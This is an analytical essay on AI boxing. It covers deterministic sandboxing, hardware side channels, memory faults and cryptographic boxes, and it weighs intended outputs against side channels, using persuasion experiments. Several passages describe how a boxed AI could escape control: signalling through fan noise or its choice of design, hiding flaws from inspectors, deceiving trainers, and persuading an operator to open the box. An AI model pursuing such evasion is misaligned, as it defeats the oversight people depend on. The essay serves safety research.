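davidad's best example is Go, a board game, when a program learns it by playing against itself. The program starts with the rules and generates all its own games, so even a billion games contain no facts beyond the rules and the program. He suggests that this is one reason people feel that AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned this way, would not kill anyone however strong it became. Strictly speaking, the rules of Go are a human invention and may say a little about human tastes, but they say nothing about viruses.

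His other example is a simulator of simple Newtonian physics, in which a program handles fairly rigid objects with randomly generated shapes. The simulator would be more useful to engineers than Go, but also riskier. The shapes have to be random because realistic ones would reveal facts about the outside world. A program that practiced on kitchen tools, for example, could infer something about the size and strength of human hands.

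The second condition is deterministic execution. The program gets no clock, network connection or source of true randomness, and the computer has error-correcting memory. davidad calls this "relatively elementary sandboxing", but he also says that full determinism is unusual and that standard sandboxes don't provide it. His precedent is the smart contract, a program that many computers on a blockchain run separately. Those computers have to agree on the result, so the program must give exactly the same answer on each.

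Machine learning makes this harder because training uses many processors at once. If they combine their results in whatever order they finish, small differences in speed can change the outcome. Forcing a fixed order makes some processors wait for others. davidad replied that large training runs already avoid much of this disorder because their processors need to communicate efficiently. He thought a laboratory that cared about determinism could achieve it with no noticeable loss of speed.

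One advantage of determinism is that developers can test it by repeating part of a training run on another machine, in another building, and comparing the results bit by bit. A mismatch would show that something besides the input had affected the calculation. A match would be good evidence that nothing else had affected that part of the run, although a flaw could still appear elsewhere.

davidad did not expect either condition to hold by default. He urged people at AI laboratories to argue for both, or for one if they could not get both. The two conditions protect against different things. If a system learns from careful data on an ordinary computer, it might still pick up facts about the machine and what else is running on it. If it learns from careless data on a deterministic computer, it can't pick up such local facts, but it will know whatever the data contain.

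Models trained on human text fail the first condition. Web pages and books describe human psychology, biology, computers and the laws of physics, and such text would be very unlikely in the octopus universe. davidad gave CommonCrawl, a large collection of web pages, as an example of carelessly chosen data. Deterministic execution would not fix this, because the models learn these facts from their intended inputs. His argument therefore gives little reassurance about today's language models.

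### Objections about hardware

Several commenters on *Side-channels* doubted that the inward direction was so easy to close. One objection was that even a deterministic program can learn about the computer it runs on. Computers usually store numbers with fractional parts in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of addition can affect the result. On a machine that keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 0.4. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

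A program that sums a long list could use such differences to work out how the computer divides the list among its processors. This could help it guess the type of computer, and perhaps where that computer has security flaws.

davidad answered that binary floating-point numbers are a natural choice that builders in many possible worlds would make, so a program learns little from finding them. He estimated that at least 10 percent of alien computers would share one of the format's odder features, a special way of storing numbers very close to zero. On that estimate, finding the feature would give the program at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits of information. He agreed that developers should filter out some details that vary between manufacturers. The commenter replied that a few bits from each design choice add up, and that nobody knows how many bits an attack would need.

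This objection doesn't contradict the formula, because the rounding rules are part of the function $f$. But it shows that developers have to count the number format and the order of operations as inputs, along with the training data. The knowledge that leaks this way is about computers rather than virology, and it would matter mainly if the program could use it to exploit a hardware flaw.

Attacks on processor flaws such as Spectre mostly need precise timing. davidad was confident that these attacks would be "robustly impossible" if the program had no clock and no other source of unpredictable behavior. A critic called this circular, since removing all unpredictability removes every leak that depends on it. The practical question is whether anyone can remove it all. If a flaw in the processor or memory makes a result depend on how long an operation took, a program could use that flaw as a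 crude clock, and attacks that need timing would become possible again.

A mathematical proof that the program is safe would not fully settle whether the boundary can be enforced, because the proof describes an ideal machine and applies to a real one only while it behaves like the ideal. The critic thought it would be easier to build a processor without flaws than to prove that a program is safe on a flawed one.

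davidad doubted that real attacks would break deterministic execution of the kind blockchains use. Blockchains are encouraging evidence, but they differ from AI training in an important way. Many computers repeat each smart contract, so an error on one of them shows up as a disagreement. Large training runs cost too much for developers to repeat them in full many times.

### Counting memory errors

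Commenters also pointed out that error correction makes memory errors, such as those from cosmic rays, rarer without eliminating them. davidad agreed that no machine is perfect and cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in high-performance computing clusters. He estimated that training GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, takes about 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults is the rate multiplied by the device-hours. The last row of the table applies the same rates to a larger, made-up run.

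| Training run | Device-hours | Expected faults at the low rate | Expected faults at the high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, low estimate | 1 million | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3, high estimate | 3 million | 0.0006 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 processors for 100 days | 240 million | 0.048 | 4.8 |

If faults are independent, the probability of at least one is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of faults. For GPT-3, this probability is under 6 percent even with the high fault rate and the high estimate of device-hours. For the larger run, it is about 5 percent at the low rate and more than 99 percent at the high rate. davidad's conclusion that an attacker would "probably" get no information from memory errors was reasonable for GPT-3, but the expected number of faults alone does not support it for a run 80 times as long.

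The count also depends on what "device" means, and davidad does not say whether it means the same thing in both of his figures. A device in a study of memory could be a single memory chip, while a device in a training run is usually a whole processor with many chips attached. If each processor had 100 such chips, the expected number of faults in the larger run would be about 5 to 480. The number also depends on whether the study counted errors that the hardware corrected, since those never reach the program.

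Even hundreds of faults might give the program no useful information. Let $F$ be the pattern of faults and $V$ some fact about viruses. If $F$ and $V$ are independent, their mutual information $I(F; V)$ is 0, however many faults there are. A bit flipped by a cosmic ray is unpredictable to the program, but it has no connection with life on Earth. davidad made this point too, adding that no clever algorithm could extract biology from such errors.

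The argument is weaker for faults that are not random. Some errors depend on temperature or on how the program uses the memory, so their pattern could reveal something about the machine or the room. A program that can cause errors in its own hardware is more worrying than one that can only observe random faults, such as those from cosmic rays, because it can cause errors repeatedly and learn from the results. The published fault rates describe ordinary operation and don't cover a program that is trying to raise them.

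davidad did not think memory errors would teach an AI system anything, but he still recommended strong error correction because they could do damage. In his worst case, an error would flip the sign of the system's learned goal, and the system could then work against what it had previously valued.

*I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a post that builds on davidad's argument, goes further than he did. It puts the probability of a leak through inward side channels at zero if developers choose the data carefully, on the grounds that random errors can't teach a program anything. This is too strong, because davidad himself accepted that engineering is never free of faults, and the objection about crude clocks concerns effects that are not random.

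### Whether such a system would be useful

The same post predicts that this kind of boxing would involve no performance penalty. That may be nearly true of speed, but the system would be unable to do most of the work people want from AI, because it would know nothing about language, people, technology or the economy. It couldn't, for example, write a contract, diagnose a patient or find a bug in a company's software.

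Using the isolated system to make computer chips faster would break the first condition, although the system's proponents have suggested engineering as a safe and valuable subject. The system would need to know how present factories work, what tools and materials they have, and what counts as a working chip, and most of this information would be different in the octopus universe. Developers might be able to separate out a few abstract problems for the system to solve, such as how to arrange components on a grid with the least total wire, and leave everything else to people.

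Mathematics fits the condition better, because a proof from stated axioms would be equally valid in the octopus universe. Optimists hope that an isolated system could solve a few problems important enough to make the world safer. Sceptics reply that proposals for making AI safe are not held up by an unproved mathematical conjecture. A more modest suggestion is to test safety methods on isolated systems. That could be valuable, but a method that worked on a system ignorant of people might fail on one that understood them.

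The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much useful work a system can do when facts about our world are withheld from it. davidad called this "a real tradeoff". His argument also counts against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out any physical fact by pure thought. If two universes would produce the same inputs, the system cannot work out which one it is in, however long it thinks.

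### Cryptographic boxing

Deterministic execution does not prevent outward leaks. In an older proposal, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano suggested preventing them by running a dangerous AI in encrypted form, so that even the computer's heat and radio noise would reveal nothing about what the AI was doing.

The method uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. A toy version works for addition. Suppose you hide the number 5 by adding a secret 20 and hide the number 7 by adding a secret 31. A stranger who sees only 25 and 38 can add them to get 63 without learning the original numbers. You then subtract your two secrets, 51 in total, and get 12, the original sum. Fully homomorphic encryption uses much harder mathematics to allow both addition and multiplication as often as needed, which is enough to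 run any program. The cryptographer Craig Gentry had recently shown that this was possible, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for computers to solve.

In Christiano's scheme, the operators encrypt the AI along with all the information it needs, and keep the secret key well away from the computer that runs it. The AI's output is also encrypted. After a fixed time, the operators destroy the AI and run an automatic safety test on the encrypted output. They decrypt only the test's result, a single pass-or-fail bit. If the output fails, they never see it. In the original example, the AI's task is to design another AI that provably has good intentions. If that design passes, the operators run it in encrypted form and decrypt only what it produces.

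The argument that an encrypted AI leaks no information is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the AI had an effect on the world that someone could detect with a feasible amount of computation. That person could then tell an encrypted dangerous AI from an encrypted harmless program of the same length. But good encryption makes it infeasible to tell the two apart, which contradicts the assumption. The computer still gets hot and makes noise, but the pattern of heat and noise is useless without the key. Nobody can learn anything from the timing either, because the encrypted program always runs for its worst-case time.

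This covers the computer that runs the AI but not the one that handles the key. Christiano noted that calculations with the key could leak it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI might be able to recover the key from detailed sensor data. He suggested more elaborate cryptography for anyone worried about this.

### The cost of encryption

Private AI services use the same mathematics to let customers send questions to a model without revealing them to the company that runs it. Recent work on these services gives an idea of how much the encryption slows a model down. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (short pieces of text). On a single Nvidia B200 processor, the model took 241 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds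 it took without encryption. Eight processors reduced the time to 43 seconds.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent system that took 366 seconds for the same model and prompt length on an older H100 processor, compared with 370 seconds for Jayashankar and colleagues' system. At a slowdown of 12,000 times, a calculation that normally takes a day would take about 33 years.

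A full cryptographic box would take more computation. Both systems encrypt only the customer's prompt and the values that depend on it, and leave the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) readable. Christiano's scheme has to hide the AI itself, so the weights would need encryption too, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. Both measurements also cover only the first token of an answer and exclude training.

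*FHE Can't Save Us*, a 2024 critique of cryptographic boxing, estimates the overhead at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, a range that includes the measured figure. It argues that special hardware might reduce this to between 10 and 100 times in a very optimistic scenario, but that companies would not accept even a tenfold increase in training costs. It also warns that whoever held the keys to a boxed superintelligence would be dangerously powerful.

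*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) recommends secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate together, each holding a share of the data that is meaningless on its own. According to the post, this is orders of magnitude faster than homomorphic encryption and does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard. However, the computers have to exchange a great deal of data, and Fan and colleagues point out that the security of such systems depends on the parties not pooling their shares.

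The available timings don't clearly support the claim about speed. Jayashankar and colleagues took 8.8 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small language model, with homomorphic encryption on eight processors. They cite 91 seconds for an earlier system that combined homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation, so the comparison doesn't directly test multi-party computation alone.

Christiano seems to have lost interest in the idea. A comment under *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption* is evidently his, because it discusses the 2010 post as the writer's own. In it, he doubted that leaks exploited by very sophisticated AI would be an important part of the problem. He expected companies to deploy AI widely, and to get into trouble that way, long before a tightly boxed system could change the world. If anyone needed protection against side channels, he thought ordinary methods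 would add far less overhead, and that even a tenfold overhead was probably too much. Another commenter suggested isolated computers inside metal cages that block radio waves, with one-way data links and a complete reset after every test.

### The answer that comes out

Christiano acknowledged in his original post that even if encryption were perfect and added no overhead, the operators would eventually decrypt something. The scheme therefore needs an automatic filter that lets useful answers through without leaving the AI enough freedom to do harm. When commenters criticized the quarantine, he replied that "the weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine."

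One of them thought such a test was very unlikely to arrive in time, because proof methods that keep an AI's goals intact while trusted programmers build it would not be strong enough to check a finished AI from a hostile designer. If people could do that check, they could probably build a safe AI directly. Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the boxed AI could be made to supply the proof. But he accepted that writing down what the proof should establish might be just as hard.

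The filter works best when a problem has only one correct answer and a computer can check it, as with the prime factors of a number. The AI can then give the right answer or fail, but it can't choose what to tell the operators. Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, describes a hostile genie in a bottle who can speak only through a filter you choose. The genie could still refuse to help, so even one bit of output gives it a small choice.

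Most practical problems have many acceptable answers, which gives the AI more choice. If 1,024 designs for a machine would all pass the filter, the AI can send a 10-bit message of its own through its choice of design, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. It can also choose the design with the side effects it prefers, if the filter does not test for them. The operators could ask for the cheapest design that works, so that fewer answers qualify. The filter would then have to confirm that no cheaper design exists, which may be as hard as finding the design.

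## Why intended outputs are held to be the harder part

Christiano thought the weak point of his encrypted box was the test of its output. Other writers have reached similar views for different reasons, but few rank the two kinds of channel directly.

*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* comes closest to ranking intended outputs as the harder part. It considers a box with sound cybersecurity and a physical shell that lets no covert information in or out. The risk that the AI manipulates the researchers would then come mostly from channels they had chosen to open, and the post calls such manipulation probably the biggest failure mode. This ranking applies only if the box already works.

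davidad's ranking in *Side-channels* is partial. He warns that once an output reaches human minds, its effects may be hard to avoid or even notice. Since he thinks developers can prevent inward leaks but not all outward ones, he ranks the intended output above inward side channels only. Yudkowsky and Soares make the most general claim, which is that any channel useful enough to be worth having is also dangerous.

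Behind these statements are three separate arguments, about usefulness, checking and the human reader.

### The usefulness argument

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares build on their example of the AI buried in concrete. Their argument has three premises:

1. People build a powerful AI to get changes in the world that they could not bring about themselves, such as a cure for cancer.
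2. If the box works, all of those changes have to come through the intended output channel.
3. A channel that can carry changes of that size can also carry harmful ones.

Those who consider intended outputs the harder part conclude that builders can't make an AI safe by closing its output channel, or by narrowing it until it is harmless, because the AI would no longer do what they built it for. Operators can close a side channel without that loss. Nobody needs the hum of the fan in the sealed room, for example, so silencing it takes some work but doesn't make the AI less useful.

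Alice, the AI's only contact, might be impossible to fool in conversation and still build a machine that she does not understand. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore doesn't depend on manipulation, though people often think it does. They do think a sufficiently smart AI could probably talk its gatekeeper into releasing it.

The last premise is the most open to doubt, because channels differ greatly in how much information they can carry. A test result given as a whole-number percentage has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits. A report of 1,000 words, each from a vocabulary of 1,024, could carry up to 10,000 bits. Given this difference, *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* recommends that researchers open a channel only if its expected scientific benefit is greater than the expected harm from manipulation through it. They would start with automated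 tests that return a single number, and move on to richer outputs only if the system passes.

The post therefore concludes that if a model is capable enough, adding another safety researcher to read its outputs may do more harm than good, because each reader is one more person it could manipulate. It also gives an example of a system that might be both informative and secure: an oracle that only answers multiple-choice questions, with many experts slowly auditing its answers.

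Such an oracle could be very useful. If chemists listed 1,024 compounds and asked which one to test first, the answer would carry 10 bits and could save years of work. But the chemists would have to think of the compounds themselves, so the oracle could not give them an invention beyond human reach, the subject of the first premise. It could also pick a compound that works but has a harmful side effect. The usefulness argument is therefore strong for the most ambitious uses of AI and weaker for modest ones.

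Even for ambitious uses, the argument doesn't show that every useful output is unsafe. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might one day build an AI that wants good outcomes, and that its outputs could be both powerful and safe. But they reject the hope that a box could make outputs safe if the AI's own aims did not.

### The checking argument

A natural reply is that people can inspect each answer before they use it. Yudkowsky rejects this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects powerful AI to cause a catastrophe. He argues that an AGI's outputs have their real consequences only after passing through the real world, which is huge and which people only partly understand. His reasoning has these premises:

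1. Whether an output is safe depends on its consequences.
2. The consequences depend on parts of the world that nobody fully models.
3. An inspector has only the output and an incomplete human model of the world.

Inspecting an output therefore might not reveal whether its consequences will be good. In the POMDP's notation, the inspector can read the action $a$ but doesn't know the transition probabilities $T$.

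Suppose the machine in the sealed room displays a 400-page procedure for making a new drug, with 2,000 steps. A chemist can read all of it. Every step gives a familiar chemical, a temperature and a time, and nothing looks odd. If she judges each step correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and her mistakes are independent, the probability that she judges all of them correctly is

$$0.999^{2000} \approx 0.14.$$

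She will probably misjudge at least one step. Even if she judges every step correctly, she could miss a problem that arises from two steps together. Checking all 1,999,000 pairs of steps at a minute each would take her about 17 years of full-time work.

The procedure also leaves out facts that matter. Suppose the drug slowly breaks down in warm warehouses into a substance that damages the liver in people who take a common blood pressure medicine. Nothing in the 400 pages mentions warehouses or other medicines. If nobody has made the drug before, the chemist can't look up how it behaves. She can understand every sentence of the procedure and still be unable to tell whether the drug is safe.

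She could run experiments instead of relying on inspection. The laboratory could make a small batch, store it in the heat, and test it on animals and then on volunteers. Regulators already require tests like these for drugs that people design, and the effects of those drugs depend on the same poorly understood world. So our incomplete knowledge of the world can't by itself make an AI's designs harder to check than a person's.

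The argument also needs a premise about the designer, which Yudkowsky and Soares supply. They compare checking a superintelligence's invention to studying a machine from an advanced alien race that has a strong incentive to trick you. A well-designed trial has a reasonable chance of finding an accidental flaw, but a hostile designer who knows how the trial works could choose a flaw that it will miss, such as damage that appears five years after a two-year trial ends.

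With this addition, the argument shows that a capable and hostile system could get a harmful design past its inspectors. It doesn't show that a system would be hostile, or how often harmless-looking designs from an indifferent system would be dangerous.

### The human reader

The usefulness and checking arguments would both apply even if robots carried out the AI's instructions. Having a person read the outputs adds another difficulty, because the reader is part of the safety system:

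1. The operator's judgement is a safeguard, since the operator decides whether to act on an answer and whether to open the box.
2. Answers change what the operator believes, which is why people ask for them.
3. A capable system can change people's beliefs with false or selective answers as well as with true ones.

If so, a system could weaken this safeguard through the same channel the operator is watching. It could also use the intended channel to open others. For example, a message on the screen might persuade someone to plug in a network cable, which the hum of a fan can't do.

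*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* supports this with the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's LaMDA chatbot. He came to see it as "a sweet kid", made confidential information about it public, invited a lawyer to represent it and eventually lost his job. According to the post, LaMDA probably wasn't trying to influence him. The case shows that conversation with an AI can lead an informed employee to break his employer's rules, but one case can't show how often this happens.

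Controlled experiments give better evidence that AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, used six models from four companies.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards the participants rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table gives each human group's effect compared with the control group, and the AI's lead over that human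 group, in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Preparation or experience | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected online workers | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | About eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
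| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 earlier conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. In most of the groups, the best persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within their own experiment. The same method gives the AI a lead of 6.0 points over the uncoached debaters. Coaching seemed to narrow the gap, but the debaters' own effect improved too little to distinguish from chance.

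The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could deliver. It wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

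Across the human and AI groups, the average number of factual claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

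For a boxed AI, these results suggest that an operator's impression of honesty is a poor test of whether an answer is true. They also suggest an easy precaution, making the system write short messages and wait before sending them. But even with those limits, the AI was as persuasive as coached elite debaters.

The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

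In a follow-up survey five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This fading would limit an attempt to change public opinion, but it would protect an operator less, since opening a box might take only one decision.

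The experiments measured how well models could persuade when researchers instructed them to. The instructions were to use information in the policy experiments and facts about what a donation would achieve in the charity experiment. A system can follow such an instruction without having any goal of its own, just as a debater can argue for a position they reject. Hackenburg and colleagues' results therefore don't show that a system would try to change a reader's mind when asked an ordinary question, or that it would use persuasion to escape.

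The results support the premise that AI can change beliefs with inaccurate claims, but they don't show that an AI could talk a trained operator into opening a box. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger about policy or a small donation, and they had no duty to resist. The results also leave open whether a boxed system would use inaccurate claims to change beliefs on its own initiative.

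### The chess comparison

All three arguments become much less worrying if the system is not trying to affect the world. Chess programs show that this is possible for some tasks. A strong program searches a vast number of continuations and picks excellent moves, but it doesn't threaten its opponent or try to stop anyone from switching it off. Its moves do have effects outside the game, since a player who loses may feel upset or miss out on prize money, but the program doesn't choose its moves for those effects.

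Critics of the view that any AI capable of science must be dangerous argue that developers could select a system's outputs for scientific merit, without considering how anyone would use them. The system would get better at producing insights, and their effects on the world would be side effects. Hubinger's proposal for an agent whose objective concerns only its output has a similar purpose.

A program that plays Pac-Man affects the world, but even the best possible Pac-Man strategy is harmless. This is a good objection to the idea that every output is dangerous because it affects the world. The disagreement is about which tasks require a system to reason about people and the outside world, and whether it can do so without coming to care about the results.

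One reply is that ambitious science differs from chess, whose complete rules let a computer determine exactly who has won. A research project that would take many people several years keeps running into obstacles that nobody listed in advance. So someone has to specify the project by its outcome, such as a working treatment, and the system has to keep finding new ways to reach it. On this view, a system that can do such work will behave much like an agent pursuing a goal in the world. Because developers train it by rewarding behavior, they can't be sure which goal it has learned.

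Measuring scientific merit is another difficulty. If human judges score the answers, a system can do well by convincing them, so the judges become part of what it optimizes for. Developers could instead score predictions against the results of past experiments, which a persuasive answer couldn't change. This works for questions that experiments have already answered, but not for judging a new treatment.

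Mathematics is the area of research most like chess, because a computer can check a formal proof. One critic points out that AI systems have recently proved important theorems and, as far as anyone can tell, behaved well while doing so. This counts against the claim that any system capable of novel research will try to take control. It is weaker evidence about systems that design drugs or run laboratories, whose success depends on what happens outside the computer.

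A system that stayed strictly within science would still be unsafe to use without checks. If it ignores the effects of its outputs, it ignores harmful effects as well as useful ones. A correct procedure for making a poison could have as much scientific merit as one for making the antidote. The chess comparison addresses the fear that the system will scheme through its outputs, but not the checking argument's broader point that an output may have consequences nobody foresaw.

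People sometimes trust outputs they can't evaluate. Someone watching a strong Go program may not understand its next move, but can rely on the move to help it win because they know the program is designed to win. Similarly, knowing a system's aim could replace checking each output. However, the developers of the machine that answers questions about the liver could not infer its aim from its behavior, and even with a good aim, the machine would still need to make good predictions.

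### When checking is easier than producing

The checking argument is weakest for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to test, such as sudoku. Solving a puzzle may take an hour, but anyone can confirm in a minute or two that each row, column and box contains every digit once. It doesn't matter how clever or hostile the solver was, because the rules define exactly what counts as a solution.

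Optimists think people can test a system's work on many useful tasks without relying on its account of its own reliability. They can test a chess program by making it play, predictions about questionnaire answers by giving people the questionnaire, and predictions about experiments by withholding some of the results. Machine-checked proofs, where they are possible, would extend the list.

Other tasks cannot be tested safely. One is judging whether a long set of instructions will produce the machine people asked for, in the spirit of their request. Another is predicting how people will react to any text an AGI might write, since a direct test would require showing them the text.

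One proposal is to use the testable tasks to help with those that can't be tested. Developers could train systems to evaluate arguments, measure the systems' accuracy on arguments whose conclusions people can verify, and then use the best systems on arguments whose conclusions people can't verify. Competing systems could also search for cases where two programs pass all the tests but disagree about a new question, which would show that the tests had not settled the answer.

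The difficulty is that a system that gives correct answers whenever people can check them might still give different answers when they can't. Supporters of the proposal hope to study how well various requirements generalize before relying on any of them. Some opponents doubt that a system that only writes sentences could do enough. They expect that if AI prevents a disaster, it will do so by acting directly in the world, for example by building new technology.

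In the chemist's problem, a single answer can have some properties that people can check and others that they can't. A laboratory can test whether the drug binds to its target much more easily than it can design the drug. There is no comparable test for whether the drug will harm anyone over the next thirty years. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it when people can state the property they want and observe it soon. Many answers would be worth having for such properties alone, but a claim that an answer is safe usually covers more than these tests can establish.

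### Whether the boundary is the solved half

The ranking can also seem true for the trivial reason that if a box has no unintended channels, all the remaining risk must come through the intended one. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* assumes such a box in reaching its conclusion about information channels, so the conclusion doesn't show whether the box is easier to build than a safe output.

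A numerical example shows how much depends on that assumption. Let $b$ be the probability that the boundary fails, $d$ the probability of a disaster if it fails, and $h$ the probability of a disaster from intended outputs if it holds. The risk from boundary failure is $bd$, and the risk from intended outputs is $(1-b)h$. The values below are made up, with $d = 0.5$ and $h = 0.1$ in both rows.

| Probability that the boundary fails | Risk from boundary failure | Risk from intended outputs |
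|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.099 |
| 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.060 |

The intended outputs account for nearly all of the risk when the boundary is strong but less than a quarter of it when the boundary is weak, even though the outputs themselves are no safer.

Views about $b$ differ widely. *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* treats inward leaks as a solved problem, given careful data and the right sandbox. A commenter on *Side-channels* replied that a single exploitable bug could open an unintended inward channel, and that this would be enough to lose. Neither view is about typical commercial systems. Many of these can run code, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that the limits on that code are regularly broken.

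People who accept that intended outputs are the harder part can still think the boundary deserves more work now. The next year may be better spent on an easier problem that nobody has bothered to solve than on a hard one with no good approach. davidad made a similar argument in his appeal to people at AI laboratories.

### What "harder" can mean

Writers who compare the two problems use "harder" in different senses, and the ranking is more convincing in some senses than in others.

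"Harder" could mean more expensive. Closing side channels can take an enormous amount of computation if it requires homomorphic encryption. But shielded rooms and isolated computers are much cheaper, and one room can protect every answer a machine gives. Restricting the intended channel means the operators lose answers they wanted. Careful checking also adds an expense for each new answer, and a drug trial can cost more than the computer that designed the drug. Which problem is more expensive depends on how strong the isolation has to be and how much the operators want to ask.

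"Harder" could also mean less testable. Engineers can check a deterministic computation by repeating part of it, and they can put microphones and radio receivers around the box to look for leaks. Testing whether a system will refrain from causing harm is more dangerous. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this the central challenge in giving advanced AI safe aims. If safety depends on the AI rejecting an opportunity to take control, the only direct test is to give it a real one, and people may not get a second try if the AI takes it.

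Developers can run safer tests in simulated situations, but they have to assume the system will behave the same way in real ones. Monitoring the boundary doesn't remove this uncertainty, because a system can deceive its trainers entirely through its intended output channel, as a commenter on Byrnes's *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* points out.

In the strongest sense, intended outputs are harder because nobody can specify what a safe output is. For inward side channels, engineers can state the goal briefly in mathematics, $I(Y; W \mid X) = 0$, even if they fail to achieve it. To specify that a text will have good effects, they would have to decide which effects count, for whom and over how long, and then work out how the text would lead to those effects in a world that nobody fully models.

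Intended outputs can be specified for some tasks, at least in large part. The rules of a sudoku puzzle are its specification, and engineers designing a bridge can write down loads and safety margins that cover most of what they care about. A request such as "find a cure for this cancer" has no complete specification at present. The operators can list the harms they know to look for, but a capable system may find a treatment with effects not on their list.

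## How training can reward influence on the world

Operators who can't specify a safe output might aim more modestly for a system that never chooses its outputs for their effects on the world. Strong chess programs already work this way. Whether a more general system would depends on its training, because some training methods reward a system for changing the world.

### Sorting computation by its reasons

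In 2021 Byrnes tried to define the property such a system should have. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes an AGI in which one component learns a model of the world by predicting data and correcting its mistakes, while other components use the model to plan and act. Byrnes wanted an argument that the first component would only model the world, and not try to seize computing power or manipulate anyone.

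He distinguishes two kinds of consequences that a step in a running algorithm can have. Within-universe consequences happen entirely inside the intended algorithm, as when one step adds two numbers and a later step uses the total, while 4th-wall-breaking consequences pass through the world outside it. The second term comes from theatre, where an actor who addresses the audience breaks the imaginary fourth wall of the stage.

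We can tell them apart by imagining the same algorithm running under homomorphic encryption in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. The later step would still use the total, for the same reasons, so that consequence is within-universe. But no laboratory could order a test because of a word that nobody can see or decrypt, so the order is a 4th-wall-breaking consequence of displaying the word.

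Every processing step has some effect on the outside world, if only because it warms the chip. Byrnes therefore classifies processing by why its steps happen. In within-universe processing, no operation is more or less likely because of its anticipated 4th-wall-breaking consequences. All other processing is 4th-wall-breaking. He compares incidental effects to a tornado in Kansas that results from a butterfly flapping its wings in Mexico three months earlier, since the tornado doesn't explain why the butterfly flapped them.

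"Anticipated" does not require an explicit forecast. Suppose a robot that learns by trial and error moves its arm at random, receives a reward and repeats the movement. It repeats the movement partly because of what the first one did in the room, so its processing breaks the fourth wall even though it planned nothing. A simulated robot that learns by the same method does only within-universe processing, because the simulated room is part of the algorithm.

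The Cartesian boundary classifies effects by the route they take, while Byrnes's distinction concerns why the processing happens. Every combination of the two can occur inside the sealed room.

| | Effect through the intended output channel | Effect through a side channel |
|---|---|---|
| Within-universe processing | The machine displays "no" because its data indicate that the compound is harmless, and the laboratory then tests it. | A hard calculation speeds up the fan, and someone in the corridor hears it. |
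| 4th-wall-breaking processing | The machine displays "no" because the laboratory will then test the compound. | The machine runs a pointless calculation so that the rhythm of the fan will carry a message. |

A machine that picks an ordinary answer for its effect on the reader breaks the fourth wall without using a side channel. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because the machine's reasons for a step are inside a trained network, where they are much harder to find than a side channel.

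### Forecasts that make themselves true

Training can produce 4th-wall-breaking processing even if the only task is to make accurate forecasts. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely because someone makes it. Demski explored the problem in a 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a machine whose forecasts affect the events it forecasts.

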